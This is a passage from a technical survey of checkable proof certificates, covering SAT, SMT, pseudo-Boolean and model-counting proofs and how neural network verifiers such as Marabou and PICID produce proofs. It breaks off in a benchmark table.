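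Checking a proof as it arrives also avoids storing it. Szeider sent 174 terabytes of proofs through Lean this way for a problem about hexagons, without writing any certificate to disk. On a sample of that work, checking took about a quarter as much processor time as solving. The disadvantage is that nobody can recheck the certificates later without solving the problem again. (Every certificate passed, but Szeider does not claim the combined theorem, because an earlier version of the tool had recorded the results in a way that made them inconsistent with each other.)

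These ratios depend on the proof. For a problem about Keller graphs, importing the proof into Lean took 199 CPU hours, while solving the problem took 50.6. The argument that removed symmetric cases accounted for 180 of the 199 hours.

A verified checker need not be slower than an unverified one. On one processor thread, Philipp's verified checker was as fast as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker. He ran these tests on a laptop that was also doing other work, so the timings are only a rough guide.

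### Formulas with no short resolution proof

For some formulas every resolution proof is long, and faster checkers do not make the proofs shorter. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole takes only one. The formula has a variable for every pair of a pigeon and a hole. Its clauses require every pigeon to be in some hole and forbid any two pigeons to share one. For 10 pigeons and 9 holes, the formula has 90 variables and 415 clauses, and Szeider's LRAT certificate for it is 63.4 MB.

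Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that these proofs must grow exponentially. For some constant c greater than 1 and every large enough n, any resolution proof of the formula has at least c^n clauses, while the formula itself has only about n³/2.

Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi simplified the argument in 1996. They first rewrote "pigeon i is not in hole j" as "another pigeon is in hole j", which means the same when every hole is full. They then proved that every resolution proof contains a long clause, one that mentions at least a fixed fraction of all the pigeon-hole pairs.

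Suppose a proof had fewer than c^n clauses. Each long clause mentions so many pairs that some pair must appear in, say, a tenth of the long clauses. Assigning that pigeon to that hole makes every clause that mentions the pair true. Those clauses drop out, leaving a proof for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. Each repetition removes another tenth of the remaining long clauses. If c is close enough to 1, none are left while most of the holes are still empty. The result is a pigeonhole proof without a long clause, which is impossible.

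The limit also applies to clause learning, because solvers derive their learned clauses by resolution. It still applies when the proof file leaves out the resolution steps, as RUP files do. Heule and colleagues note that RUP does not change what short proofs can express, although it matters a great deal in practice. A solver that only learns clauses in this way therefore needs exponential time on pigeonhole formulas, however well it guesses.

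### Stronger rules and what remains hard

Extended resolution can shorten proofs by letting them define new variables, which ordinary resolution does not allow. A proof may introduce a new variable x and define it as, for example, "a and b". In 1976, Stephen Cook used such definitions to give proofs of the pigeonhole principle whose length grows only polynomially with the number of pigeons.

Cook's proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Any pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole that the last pigeon occupied, and everyone else stays put. The proof defines a new variable for each remaining pigeon i and hole j, which is true if:

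- pigeon i was already in hole j, or
- pigeon i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j.

If the original arrangement had no shared holes, neither does the new one. Repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible without sharing.

DRAT can express these proofs, because the clauses that define a new variable pass the RAT test. Heule and colleagues state that DRAT and extended resolution are equally powerful, meaning that a proof in either system can be translated into a proof in the other that is at most polynomially larger.

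Other rules avoid new variables. RAT changes the value of one variable to show that a solution remains, while a more general rule called propagation redundancy can change several at once. Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere showed in 2017 that propagation redundancy allows short pigeonhole proofs without new variables, and cake_lpr can check proofs that use the rule. Systems that add up inequalities can use an even simpler argument, because the pigeons need at least n + 1 places and the holes provide at most n.

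Finding a short proof is still difficult. A solver has to find useful definitions among a vast number of useless ones, and solvers often do not try. In Szeider's experiments, CaDiCaL ran without its technique for introducing new variables, and none of its proofs of unsatisfiability contained a RAT step. Those proofs were therefore subject to Haken's bound, even though LRAT allows shorter ones. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that even in ordinary resolution, no algorithm can always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, unless P = NP.

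Nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs exponentially long proofs in extended resolution, or that short proofs always exist. If short proofs do always exist, then NP = coNP.

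## Certificates for arithmetic, optimisation and counting

Propositional proofs cover only true/false variables, but the query for a neural network also contains inequalities such as x + 2y ≤ 3. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) covers both. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with an arithmetic solver. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a Boolean variable, and the arithmetic solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold together.

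Suppose the question is whether any real numbers x and y satisfy these constraints:

1. x + 2y ≤ 3
2. x − y ≥ 1
3. y ≥ 1 or x − y ≤ 0

Let p stand for x + 2y ≤ 3, q for x − y ≥ 1, r for y ≥ 1 and s for x − y ≤ 0. The SAT solver then works with the clauses "p", "q" and "r or s".

1. The SAT solver makes p and q true, because each has a clause to itself, and guesses that r is true.
2. The arithmetic solver finds a conflict. If y ≥ 1 and x ≥ y + 1, then x is at least 2 and x + 2y is at least 4.
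3. The arithmetic solver returns the conflict as a new clause, "not p or not q or not r".
4. The new clause forces r to be false, so "r or s" forces s to be true.
5. The arithmetic solver finds that q and s contradict each other and returns "not q or not s".
6. The five clauses are now contradictory, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable".

A propositional checker can confirm the last step by propagation, as it does for any SAT proof, but it can't confirm the two clauses from the arithmetic solver, because they don't follow from the original clauses by propositional logic alone. Each of those two clauses needs its own proof. In *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024), existing SAT tools check the propositional part, and a specialised checker for each theory checks the added clauses.

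### The Farkas lemma

For linear arithmetic, the proof of an added clause can be a short list of numbers. In the first conflict, the inequalities are as follows, rewritten so that they all use ≤:

- x + 2y ≤ 3
- −x + y ≤ −1
- −y ≤ −1

If we multiply the three inequalities by 1, 1 and 3 and add the results, the x terms cancel, and so do the y terms, because 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The right-hand side is 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, so the sum is 0 ≤ −1. This is false, so the three inequalities can't all hold. The multipliers (1, 1, 3) are the Farkas certificate. For the second conflict, the multipliers are (1, 1).

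In general, write a list of linear inequalities as Ax ≤ b, where A is the table of coefficients and b the list of right-hand sides. The Farkas lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

- some x satisfies Ax ≤ b
- some list of multipliers λ, none of them negative, satisfies λA = 0 and λb < 0.

A checker only needs the fact that both can't be true, which is easy to prove. Suppose that x satisfies Ax ≤ b and that λ has the stated properties. Inequalities still hold after being multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added together, so λAx ≤ λb. Since λA = 0, this gives 0 ≤ λb, which contradicts λb < 0.

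The checker must reject negative multipliers, because they reverse an inequality. For example, x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 are both true at x = 0, but the multipliers 1 and −1 would "prove" that 0 ≤ −1. If the SAT solver makes p false, the arithmetic solver receives the strict inequality x + 2y > 3, so the checker must also accept a sum of 0 < 0 as a contradiction.

The harder half of the lemma is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. If the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be too. The checker can then calculate exactly, even if the solver found the multipliers in floating-point arithmetic.

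Farkas' lemma applies to real numbers. The equation 2x = 1 has no whole-number solution, but no Farkas certificate can refute it, because x = 0.5 is a solution. Proofs about whole numbers therefore need a further rule.

### Alethe and its checkers

An SMT proof has to record the propositional steps and the arithmetic steps in one file. Alethe is a format for this that grew out of the proofs of one solver, veriT. Its syntax follows SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The example above becomes:

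```
(assume p  (<= (+ x (* 2.0 y)) 3.0))
(assume q  (>= (- x y) 1.0))
(assume rs (or (>= y 1.0) (<= (- x y) 0.0)))
(step t1 (cl (>= y 1.0) (<= (- x y) 0.0))
  :rule or :premises (rs))
(step t2 (cl (not (<= (+ x (* 2.0 y)) 3.0))
             (not (>= (- x y) 1.0))
             (not (>= y 1.0)))
  :rule la_generic :args (1.0 1.0 3.0))
(step t3 (cl (not (>= (- x y) 1.0))
             (not (<= (- x y) 0.0)))
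  :rule la_generic :args (1.0 1.0))
(step t4 (cl) :rule resolution :premises (t2 p t1 t3 q))
```

The `assume` lines repeat the original constraints, and the checker compares them with the input file. Each `step` line gives a clause, the rule that justifies it and the earlier lines it uses. Steps t2 and t3 are the arithmetic conflicts, with their Farkas multipliers as arguments. Step t4 derives the empty clause.

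The specification has 103 rules, according to *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* by Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues. Some rules allow a solver to skip details. *Alethe* (2021) says this makes proofs easy to produce but requires a checker powerful enough to fill in what is missing. Two rules, `hole` and `lia_generic`, leave a proof gap, meaning a step that the proof leaves to another tool. The `lia_generic` rule states a fact about integer inequalities without indicating why it is true, and confirming it can take more than polynomial time.

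Carcara is a stand-alone Alethe checker written in Rust. It reports a proof as valid, invalid or "holey". A holey proof has some steps that are gaps, but every step Carcara checked was correct. A user who treats "holey" as "valid" is trusting the solver for the gaps. Carcara can fill most of the `lia_generic` gaps in veriT's proofs by getting a detailed proof from another solver, cvc5. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, so it is part of the trusted base.

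Users who want a smaller trusted base can replay the proof in a proof assistant. Isabelle/HOL has a separate procedure for each Alethe rule. Each procedure proves the step again using only the inferences that Isabelle's small kernel permits, so a bug in a procedure can make the replay fail but can't produce a false theorem.

Sharing a format between solvers took more work than Lachnitt and colleagues expected. When they added Alethe output to cvc5, they found that the specification was ambiguous in places and that parts of Isabelle's code accepted only the kind of proofs veriT produces, not everything the standard allows. They fixed both problems, and Isabelle can now serve as an independent checker for problems written in SMT-LIB.

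*Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates proofs from cvc5's own format into the proof assistant Lean, step by step. The tool supports about 200 of the format's rules, or roughly 30%, and leaves any step it can't translate for the user to prove.

### Proving that an optimum is optimal

Pseudo-Boolean proofs supply the missing rule for whole numbers. A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear inequality whose variables are 0 or 1, with "not x" written as 1 − x. Every clause is such a constraint. For example, "a or b" is a + b ≥ 1.

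Suppose a building has three rooms and a corridor between each pair. Every corridor needs a camera in at least one of the two rooms that it connects. If a, b and c are 1 for rooms with a camera and 0 for the others, the constraints are:

- a + b ≥ 1
- b + c ≥ 1
- a + c ≥ 1

The aim is to make a + b + c as small as possible. Cameras in the first two rooms satisfy all three constraints, so two cameras are enough. Adding the constraints gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5. Since a + b + c is a whole number, it must be at least 2, so one camera is not enough.

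Without the rounding, Farkas multipliers can't prove a bound higher than 1.5, because half a camera in each room would satisfy all three constraints with that total.

*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the three rules that make up the cutting planes proof system. A proof may state that any literal is at least 0, add positive multiples of known constraints, and divide a constraint by a positive whole number, rounding every coefficient and the right-hand side up. VeriPB is a proof format and checker built on this system.

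The same calculation proves the pigeonhole principle for three pigeons and two holes. For each hole, let a, b and c be 1 if the corresponding pigeon is *not* in it and 0 if it is. No two pigeons can share a hole, which gives the same three constraints, so a + b + c ≥ 2. Each hole therefore holds at most one pigeon, and two holes can't hold all three. *PBLean* (2026) notes that cutting planes proofs of the general principle have polynomial size, so Haken's bound for resolution does not hold for cutting planes.

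To certify that a solution is optimal, a solver must provide the solution and a proof that no better one exists. In VeriPB, the solver first records its solution. Suppose the goal is to minimise a + b + c and the recorded solution has value 2. The checker confirms that this solution meets the constraints, then adds the requirement a + b + c ≤ 1, which any better solution would have to satisfy. The proof then derives a contradiction from this requirement and a + b + c ≥ 2.

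Solvers also save time by using symmetry, as in the Pythagorean triples proof. In the camera problem, the rooms are interchangeable, so a solver may add the constraint a ≥ b and search only the arrangements that satisfy it. VeriPB checks such steps with a rule that generalises RAT. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) explains that the rule allows a new constraint only if the best achievable value stays the same.

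Some optimality claims don't need this machinery. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) proves a lower bound with a single SAT query that checks whether a solution one size smaller exists, and a DRAT proof is enough to certify that none does. The paper also uses a symmetry argument, for which it gives no machine-checked proof. To fix this, it proposes rewriting the problem in pseudo-Boolean form and recording the symmetry argument in the proof.

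*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies the method to planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. One program confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost, and another checks a pseudo-Boolean proof that no plan has a lower cost. VeriPB proofs have a formally verified checker, CakePB, and PBLean turns them into Lean theorems.

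### Certified counts and probabilities

If a network violates a property on some inputs, an engineer may want to know how many. A model counter computes the number of assignments that satisfy a formula, but it outputs only that number, with no evidence a user could check to confirm it.

One method of counting is knowledge compilation, which rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that makes counting easy. Take this formula over three variables:

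- a or b
- not a or c

If a is true, the second clause requires c, and if a is false, the first clause requires b. So the formula is equivalent to the circuit "(a and c) or (not a and b)".

Two conditions make the circuit easy to count. The inputs of an "and" gate must share no variables, so that their probabilities multiply. The inputs of an "or" gate must never be true together, so that their probabilities add. Here, one input requires a and the other requires "not a".

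If the variables are independent and each is true with probability 1/2, the circuit is true with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, so four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula. If a, b and c are still independent but true with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the formula is true with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. This second calculation is a small case of probabilistic inference, and the certificate for the circuit covers both calculations.

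What remains is to prove that the circuit and the formula are equivalent. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, extended work that they first published in 2023 and that introduced a format called CPOG for these proofs. With 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c, a complete certificate for the example is:

```
3 p 4 1 3 0
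6 p 5 -1 2 0
9 s 6 4 5 4 7 0
r 6
12 a 6 -1 0 2 3 10 0
13 a 6 0 12 1 6 11 0
d 12 2 3 10 0
d 1 13 4 8 9 0
d 2 13 5 7 9 0
```

The lines have these functions:

- The first two lines define variable 4 as "a and c" and variable 5 as "not a and b". Each definition automatically adds three clauses that make the new variable equivalent to its gate, which is why the clause numbers jump from 3 to 6.
- The third line defines variable 6 as "4 or 5". Its last two numbers before the 0, clauses 4 and 7, prove that 4 and 5 are never both true. Clause 4 says that variable 4 requires a, and clause 7 says that variable 5 requires "not a".
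- The fourth line names variable 6 as the output of the circuit.
- The lines with the letter `a` after the clause number add clauses with hints, as in LRAT. They end with the clause "6", which proves that the circuit is true whenever the formula is.
- The lines that begin with `d` delete the helper clause and then the two original clauses, also with hints. Deleting the original clauses proves the converse, that the formula is true whenever the circuit is.

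A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable can delete clauses without justification. In a proof of a solution count, deleting a clause could add solutions, so the checker accepts a deletion only if the remaining clauses imply the deleted one.

RAT steps are also unsafe here, because they may remove solutions. Bryant and colleagues found that this made an earlier certification method unsound. For example, the formula "a or c" has six solutions over the variables a, b and c. The clause "b or not c" passes the RAT test, but adding it leaves only four. A faulty compiler could therefore have produced a circuit for the formula with the extra clause and passed the check, and they confirmed this with the actual tools. Their own format had a similar flaw at first. It allowed the proof that two gates are never both true to use clauses of the original formula. They discovered that this was unsafe while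 formally verifying the checker in Lean.

The evaluation used 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The compiler D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and the tools fully verified 111 of those results. For seven others, they could prove only that every solution of the circuit is a solution of the formula, which makes the count a lower bound. The remaining five were unverified.

Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn CPOG certificates into Lean theorems about the objects a user wants to count. The user proves in Lean that these objects correspond one-to-one to the solutions of the formula. In their largest example, they prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The proof needed 737 certificates totalling 7.9 terabytes, and Lean took about 90 hours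 to process them.

They also replaced the deletion proofs with a simpler check. To confirm that the circuit implies the clause "a or b", the checker works upwards from the inputs. An "and" gate implies the clause if at least one of its inputs does, and an "or" gate implies it if both do. In the example, "a and c" implies the clause because a does, and "not a and b" implies it because b does, so the whole circuit implies it.

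On the same 180 competition formulas, Fichte and Szeider obtained 96 theorems, or 104 with more time. Most of the failures occurred while compiling the circuit or generating the certificate. In a comparison on 91 certificates, the unverified CPOG checker, written in C, reported a wrong count for seven, because of a bug in how it simplified fractions. The verified checker got all 91 right. (It had relied on two unproved lemmas in a software library, which Fichte and Szeider replaced with proofs.)

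### Applications to neural networks

For ordinary ReLU networks, Marabou's proofs already use Farkas multipliers, and *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that writes Alethe proofs for Carcara to check. Counting suits binarised neural networks, in which every input and every neuron is 0 or 1. It is harder to apply to ordinary ReLU networks, because a region of real-valued inputs usually contains infinitely many points.

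A binarised neuron outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, where some of the inputs may be negated. With three unnegated inputs and k = 2, the neuron outputs 1 on the input 111. Of the seven inputs that differ from 111 in at most two places, three (100, 010 and 001) make it output 0. A robustness check would show only that the neuron is not robust at that distance, while counting also gives the proportion of nearby inputs that change the output. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that trained networks can be expected to have some violations, so asking only whether one exists may reveal little.

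A few hundred neurons in such a network can translate into millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues instead built a solver that handles "at least k" constraints directly. Its proofs have a special step that derives a clause from a neuron. For instance, if the neuron above outputs 0, its first and third inputs can't both be 1. A formally verified checker confirms each of these steps.

They tested the solver on 960 robustness queries, of which 125 were unsatisfiable, with a limit of 500 seconds each. It solved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. After the queries were translated into clauses, the SAT solver CaDiCaL and the checker cake_lpr certified 77. A pseudo-Boolean solver answered 123, but VeriPB could check only 67 of its proofs in time. While running the benchmarks through the checker, they also found a bug in their own solver that would have been hard to find by ordinary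 testing.

Yang and colleagues estimated the counts. Their counter adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2^m. The certificate contains the listed solutions, and the checker obtains and verifies proofs that there are no others. With the default settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. A formal proof supports this guarantee but assumes that the random choices are truly random.

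This method produced certified estimates for 827 of the 960 queries, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The older method, which translates the network into clauses, produced them for 41. The translation introduces very many extra variables, and the certificate must give each one a value in every solution it lists.

Yang and colleagues don't give the sizes of the networks in the benchmark. They say earlier logic-based methods were limited to networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, and that one solver handled thousands of neurons but without proofs. They hope to extend certified reasoning to large binarised vision and language models in future work.

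## Producing a proof from a neural network verifier

A proof about a ReLU network needs two kinds of step: Farkas multipliers to refute linear constraints, and clauses to keep track of the neurons' phases. Everything in a typical verification query is linear except the ReLUs. A verifier such as Marabou therefore solves the linear part first and splits into cases only when it has to:

1. Solve the linear constraints. If they have no solution, this part of the query is unsatisfiable.
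2. If they have a solution, check whether it also satisfies every ReLU. If it does, it is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron and create two smaller queries, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
4. Repeat from step 1 on both.

Each split makes one more neuron linear, so the search must end. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the original query is unsatisfiable.

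Even before a split, the solver knows some linear facts about each ReLU. The output is at least 0 and at least as large as the input. For the example network, let a1 = h1 − x and a2 = h2 − x be the gaps between output and input, neither of which can be negative. The linear part of the query then has three equations:

1. h1 − h2 − y = 0
2. h1 − x − a1 = 0
3. h2 − x − a2 = 0

It also bounds the variables. The input x is between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 are between 0 and 1, a1 and a2 are at least 0, and y is at least 0.25.

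The solver might return x = 0, h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. These values satisfy all the equations and bounds, but ReLU(0) is 0, so h1 can't be 1. The verifier then splits on h1. The inactive branch adds the bounds x ≤ 0 and h1 ≤ 0, and the active branch adds x ≥ 0 and a1 ≤ 0. Because of the gap variables, a split changes only the bounds, not the equations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* says this makes the search faster in practice.

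### The whole proof for the example network

Isac and colleagues record the search as a proof tree. Each inner node is a split, and each leaf contains a Farkas vector with one multiplier for each equation. The multipliers may be negative, because an equation stays true when both sides are multiplied by a negative number. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and calculates the largest value the left-hand side can take within the bounds. The right-hand side is 0, so if the largest value is negative, the combined equation can't hold.

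If h1 is inactive, the vector is (1, 0, 0), which selects the first equation:

h1 − h2 − y = 0

In this branch h1 is at most 0, h2 is at least 0 and y is at least 0.25, so the left-hand side is at most 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. In other words, h1 = 0 and h2 ≥ 0 give y ≤ 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25.

If h1 is active, the vector is (1, −1, 1). The checker takes the first equation, subtracts the second and adds the third. The terms with x, h1 and h2 cancel, which leaves:

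a1 − a2 − y = 0

In this branch a1 is at most 0, so the largest value is again 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. In other words, y ≤ 0 because h1 = x and h2 ≥ x.

The complete proof tree is:

```
split on h1
  inactive (x ≤ 0, h1 ≤ 0): vector (1, 0, 0)
  active   (x ≥ 0, a1 ≤ 0): vector (1, -1, 1)
```

This proof needs only two cases, while trying every combination of phases took four. It does not split on h2, because h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x hold in both of h2's phases.

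The tree can also be written as clauses. Let p stand for "h1 is active". The first leaf rules out h1 being inactive, which gives the clause "p", and the second rules out h1 being active, which gives "not p". Resolving these two clauses produces the empty clause, so the query is unsatisfiable.

### Bounds and lemmas

Verifiers tighten the bounds on variables to avoid splits. For example, the first equation gives h1 = h2 + y, so h1 is at least 0.25. A single run can include many thousands of such deductions, and many of them are not needed for the final contradiction. Storing a separate proof of each would waste a lot of memory.

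Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one recording how to derive its current lower bound and the other its upper bound. When the verifier derives a new bound from earlier ones, it combines their vectors, so the new vector always refers to the original bounds and those added by splits or lemmas. With n variables and m equations, this takes 2nm numbers, however many bounds the verifier tightens. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one of its vectors from the other gives the Farkas vector for the leaf.

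Some bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU function and not from any combination of equations. For example, h1 ≥ 0.25 means that h1 must be active, because an inactive neuron outputs 0. So a1 ≤ 0. The proof records a deduction like this as a lemma with three parts:

- the bound it starts from, h1 ≥ 0.25, with a Farkas vector that proves it
- the bound it concludes, a1 ≤ 0
- the rule that leads from one to the other.

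The checker accepts only rules from a list fixed in advance. If that list includes the rule used here, the example network needs no split. The lemma gives a1 ≤ 0 at the root of the tree, and the vector (1, −1, 1) then refutes the whole query.

The checker first compares the root of the proof tree with the query, then visits every node. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query. It also checks each lemma and multiplies out the vector at each leaf. Rounding problems are less likely because none of these steps requires division.

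Isac and colleagues tested the method on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 queries were unsatisfiable, and its proofs had over 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, but these came from 16 queries, so about one proof in seven had a faulty leaf. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed that all 77 leaves were unsatisfiable, taking less than 20 seconds per query, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its vectors were wrong.

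Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries. However, Marabou ran without the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. An engineer who relies on these methods could lose more time by switching them off. Marabou also simplified each query before starting the proof, so the check does not cover mistakes in the simplification.

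### Making the proof smaller

A verifier stores a lemma when it finds it, before it can tell whether the proof will need it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes how to remove the lemmas that turn out to be unnecessary. Whenever a branch ends in a contradiction, the procedure works backwards from the leaf:

1. Multiply out the leaf's vector and find the bounds that it uses. A variable with a positive coefficient uses its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient uses its lower bound.
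2. List the lemmas that supplied those bounds.
3. Remove lemmas from the list if the contradiction still holds without them.
4. Mark the remaining lemmas as needed, and repeat the procedure on the vector that proves each of them. Consider only lemmas that the verifier learned earlier, so that the procedure can't go round in circles.
5. Once the search has finished with a part of the tree, delete the unmarked lemmas from that part.

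In the inactive branch of the example network, x ≤ 0, so the second neuron must be inactive too. The verifier might record this as the lemma h2 ≤ 0. Because h2 has a negative coefficient in the leaf equation h1 − h2 − y = 0, the contradiction uses only the lower bound of h2. The lemma gives an upper bound, so the procedure can delete it.

Step 3 relies on the fact that many contradictions still hold with looser bounds. In the paper's example, a lemma lowers one variable's upper bound from 1 to 0, and the left-hand side at a leaf is then at most −2. With the old bound, the left-hand side could rise to −1, which is still negative, so the contradiction at that leaf holds without the lemma.

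If a leaf uses several lemmas, the procedure removes them in order of contribution, smallest first, and stops before the contradiction would fail. This removes as many lemmas as possible for that one vector, but it may not give the smallest proof overall. Suppose a contradiction still holds after losing a total contribution of up to 1, and it uses two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6. The procedure can remove only one of them, and would normally choose the one that contributes 0.5. If another part of the proof needs that lemma anyway, it is better to remove the other one. The procedure therefore doesn't try to remove lemmas that it has already marked as needed.

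Another version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because removing one of these can make a whole chain of earlier lemmas unnecessary.

On six benchmarks, this version reduced the average proof size by 37–82% and the checking time by 30–88%. The paper reports that the verifier took 7–20% longer to run, although it was slightly faster on one benchmark. For ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 leaves and lemmas to 53,000, and the checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8. Even the largest average reduction made proofs only about six times smaller, which is less than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper's conclusion.

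The savings in memory also let Marabou finish more queries. With a limit of 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 unsatisfiable. When the procedure ran without step 3, Marabou never ran out of memory and proved 107 unsatisfiable. Adding step 3 made proofs smaller on the queries that every version finished, but it reduced the number proved unsatisfiable to 104 in the first version and 96 in the second. On a benchmark of image classifiers, step 3 helped slightly. The original Marabou proved 107 queries unsatisfiable, compared with 118 using the procedure without step 3, and 122 and 119 using the two versions with it.

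### Learning clauses about neurons

Unlike removing lemmas, clause learning prevents the verifier from reaching the same contradiction in many branches. Verifiers can apply it to the phases of neurons.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes a verifier called NeuralSAT that works this way. It has a Boolean variable for each neuron, which is true if the neuron is active. NeuralSAT guesses a neuron's phase (active or inactive), propagates the consequences through its clauses, and checks whether the linear constraints still have a solution. If they do, it also calculates bounds on the output, using a relaxation for neurons whose phase is undecided. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly some things it can't. If the bounds rule out a violation, NeuralSAT learns a clause and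 backtracks. The bounds sometimes also show that a neuron can have only one phase, so NeuralSAT doesn't have to guess it.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two hidden neurons and violates its property only if the output is greater than 0. NeuralSAT first assumes that the second neuron is inactive. The output is then at most −1, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "the second neuron is active". With that neuron active, the bounds force the first neuron to be active too, and the linear constraints then have no solution. NeuralSAT learns the clause "the second neuron is inactive" and stops, because the two clauses contradict each other. They have the same form as "p" and "not p" in the proof for the example network.

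NeuralSAT also restarts its search from time to time. It discards its guesses, keeps the clauses it has learned and tries the neurons in a different order. On 60 image-classification problems chosen to be hard, restarts increased the number of properties proved within 30 minutes from 38 to 58. Duong and colleagues didn't test a version without clause learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much clause learning helps by itself.

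In the largest problem, which had 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 literals on average. A clause of that length rules out 2^62448 combinations of phases, but that is only one in 65,536 of all the combinations.

Across five benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties. α-β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2022, proved 452 without learning clauses, so clause learning isn't necessary for handling large networks. Marabou, which didn't learn clauses either, did slightly better than NeuralSAT on the two benchmarks with small networks but failed on the larger networks.

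### Reading clauses off the proof

Shorter learned clauses are more useful because they rule out more combinations. The simplest method puts every guess made so far into the clause, including guesses unrelated to the conflict. Some verifiers shorten the clause by running a solver again to find which guesses contributed to the conflict. *PICID* describes a verifier that gets this information from the Farkas vector, which the verifier already needs for the proof.

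PICID uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL to choose phases and Marabou to check the linear constraints. When Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID builds a new clause by tracing the bounds in the contradiction back to their sources, as in proof minimisation. If a bound comes from a lemma, PICID continues with the vector that proves the lemma. If it comes from a guess, PICID adds the opposite of the guess to the clause, and if it comes from the original query, PICID adds nothing.

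Leaving lemmas aside, suppose PICID is working on the example network and CaDiCaL guesses that h2 is inactive, then that h1 is inactive. Marabou finds a contradiction with the vector (1, 0, 0), which uses the upper bound of h1 and the lower bounds of h2 and y. Only the bound on h1 comes from a guess, since h2 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.25 were in the query from the start. PICID therefore learns the clause "h1 is active". A clause made from both guesses, "h1 is active or h2 is active", would still leave the verifier to rule out the case in which h1 is inactive and h2 is active.

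CaDiCaL then undoes both guesses and makes h1 active. Marabou finds the second contradiction, and PICID learns the clause "h1 is inactive". If these are clauses 1 and 2, CaDiCaL's part of the proof is a single line of LRAT:

```
3 0 1 2 0
```

This line derives the empty clause from clauses 1 and 2. PICID translates it into a resolution step in Alethe and puts that step in the same file as the arithmetic.

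The Farkas vectors need conversion because Alethe requires a multiplier for every inequality as well as every equation. For the inactive branch, PICID would write 1 for the first equation and 1 each for h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.25. PICID calculates the multipliers in exact arithmetic, although Marabou finds the vectors in floating point. Marabou tests whether each vector gives a contradiction before using it. If a vector doesn't, PICID leaves a gap in the proof at that point.

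The proof's description of a ReLU also matters, because the checker assumes it is correct. PICID's published example assumes that exactly one of the two phases holds, which is slightly wrong because the bounds for both phases are true when a neuron's input is exactly 0. The example's steps are still valid for a real ReLU, since they rely only on at least one phase holding.

PICID divides a query into smaller ones and solves them in parallel on several processor cores. A final set of steps then combines their proofs into a proof for the original query. PICID supports only ReLU networks so far.

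### How PICID performed

The February 2026 version of the paper compares PICID with Marabou on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP. ACAS Xu is the collision-avoidance system, CERSYVE contains networks that act as safety certificates for control systems, SafeNLP tests the robustness of text classifiers, and MNIST_FC tests classifiers of handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, the researchers changed Marabou to write its proofs in Alethe too. The table shows single-core results, with Marabou's figure first and PICID's second.

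| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Queries | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Average solving time | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 40 / 41 | 84 / 98 | 647 / 256 s | 566 / 173 s |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 20 | 10 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 253 / 90 s | 272 / 80 s |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 1,080 | 576 / 626 | 204 / 249 | 115 / 19 s | 232 / 50 s |
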